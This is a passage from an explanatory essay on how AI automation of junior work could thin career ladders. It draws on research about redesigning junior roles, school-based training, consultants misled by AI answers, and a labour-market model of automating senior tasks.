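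Firms could also redesign junior jobs around checking AI's work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes a possible career path in call centers, in which workers move from handling calls to taking difficult cases, then to evaluating quality, designing AI conversations and finally supervising operations. Juniors would learn from the AI's mistakes instead of from routine calls. The paper leaves open whether firms will pay for this or simply hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere.

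Schools could take over some of the training. Students can often borrow for tuition, and a school doesn't lose its investment when a graduate changes employers. But longer schooling would further delay people's earnings, and that delay makes careers less attractive in the model by Asriyan and colleagues. Classrooms may also be a poor place to learn judgment. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that people acquire expertise through immersion, and describes a study in which consultants performed about 19 percentage points worse when they used AI on a task it couldn't solve. They lacked the expertise to notice that its confident-sounding answers were wrong.

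The shortage would matter much less if AI could do senior work before today's seniors retired. In the model by Asriyan and colleagues, automating senior tasks has the opposite effect to automating junior ones. It raises junior pay and lowers senior pay, so careers become more attractive to young people and long-run output rises. The losers would be people who had accepted low pay as juniors in the hope of earning more later. If AI takes over junior tasks now and senior tasks in 15 years, that would include many people starting their careers today.
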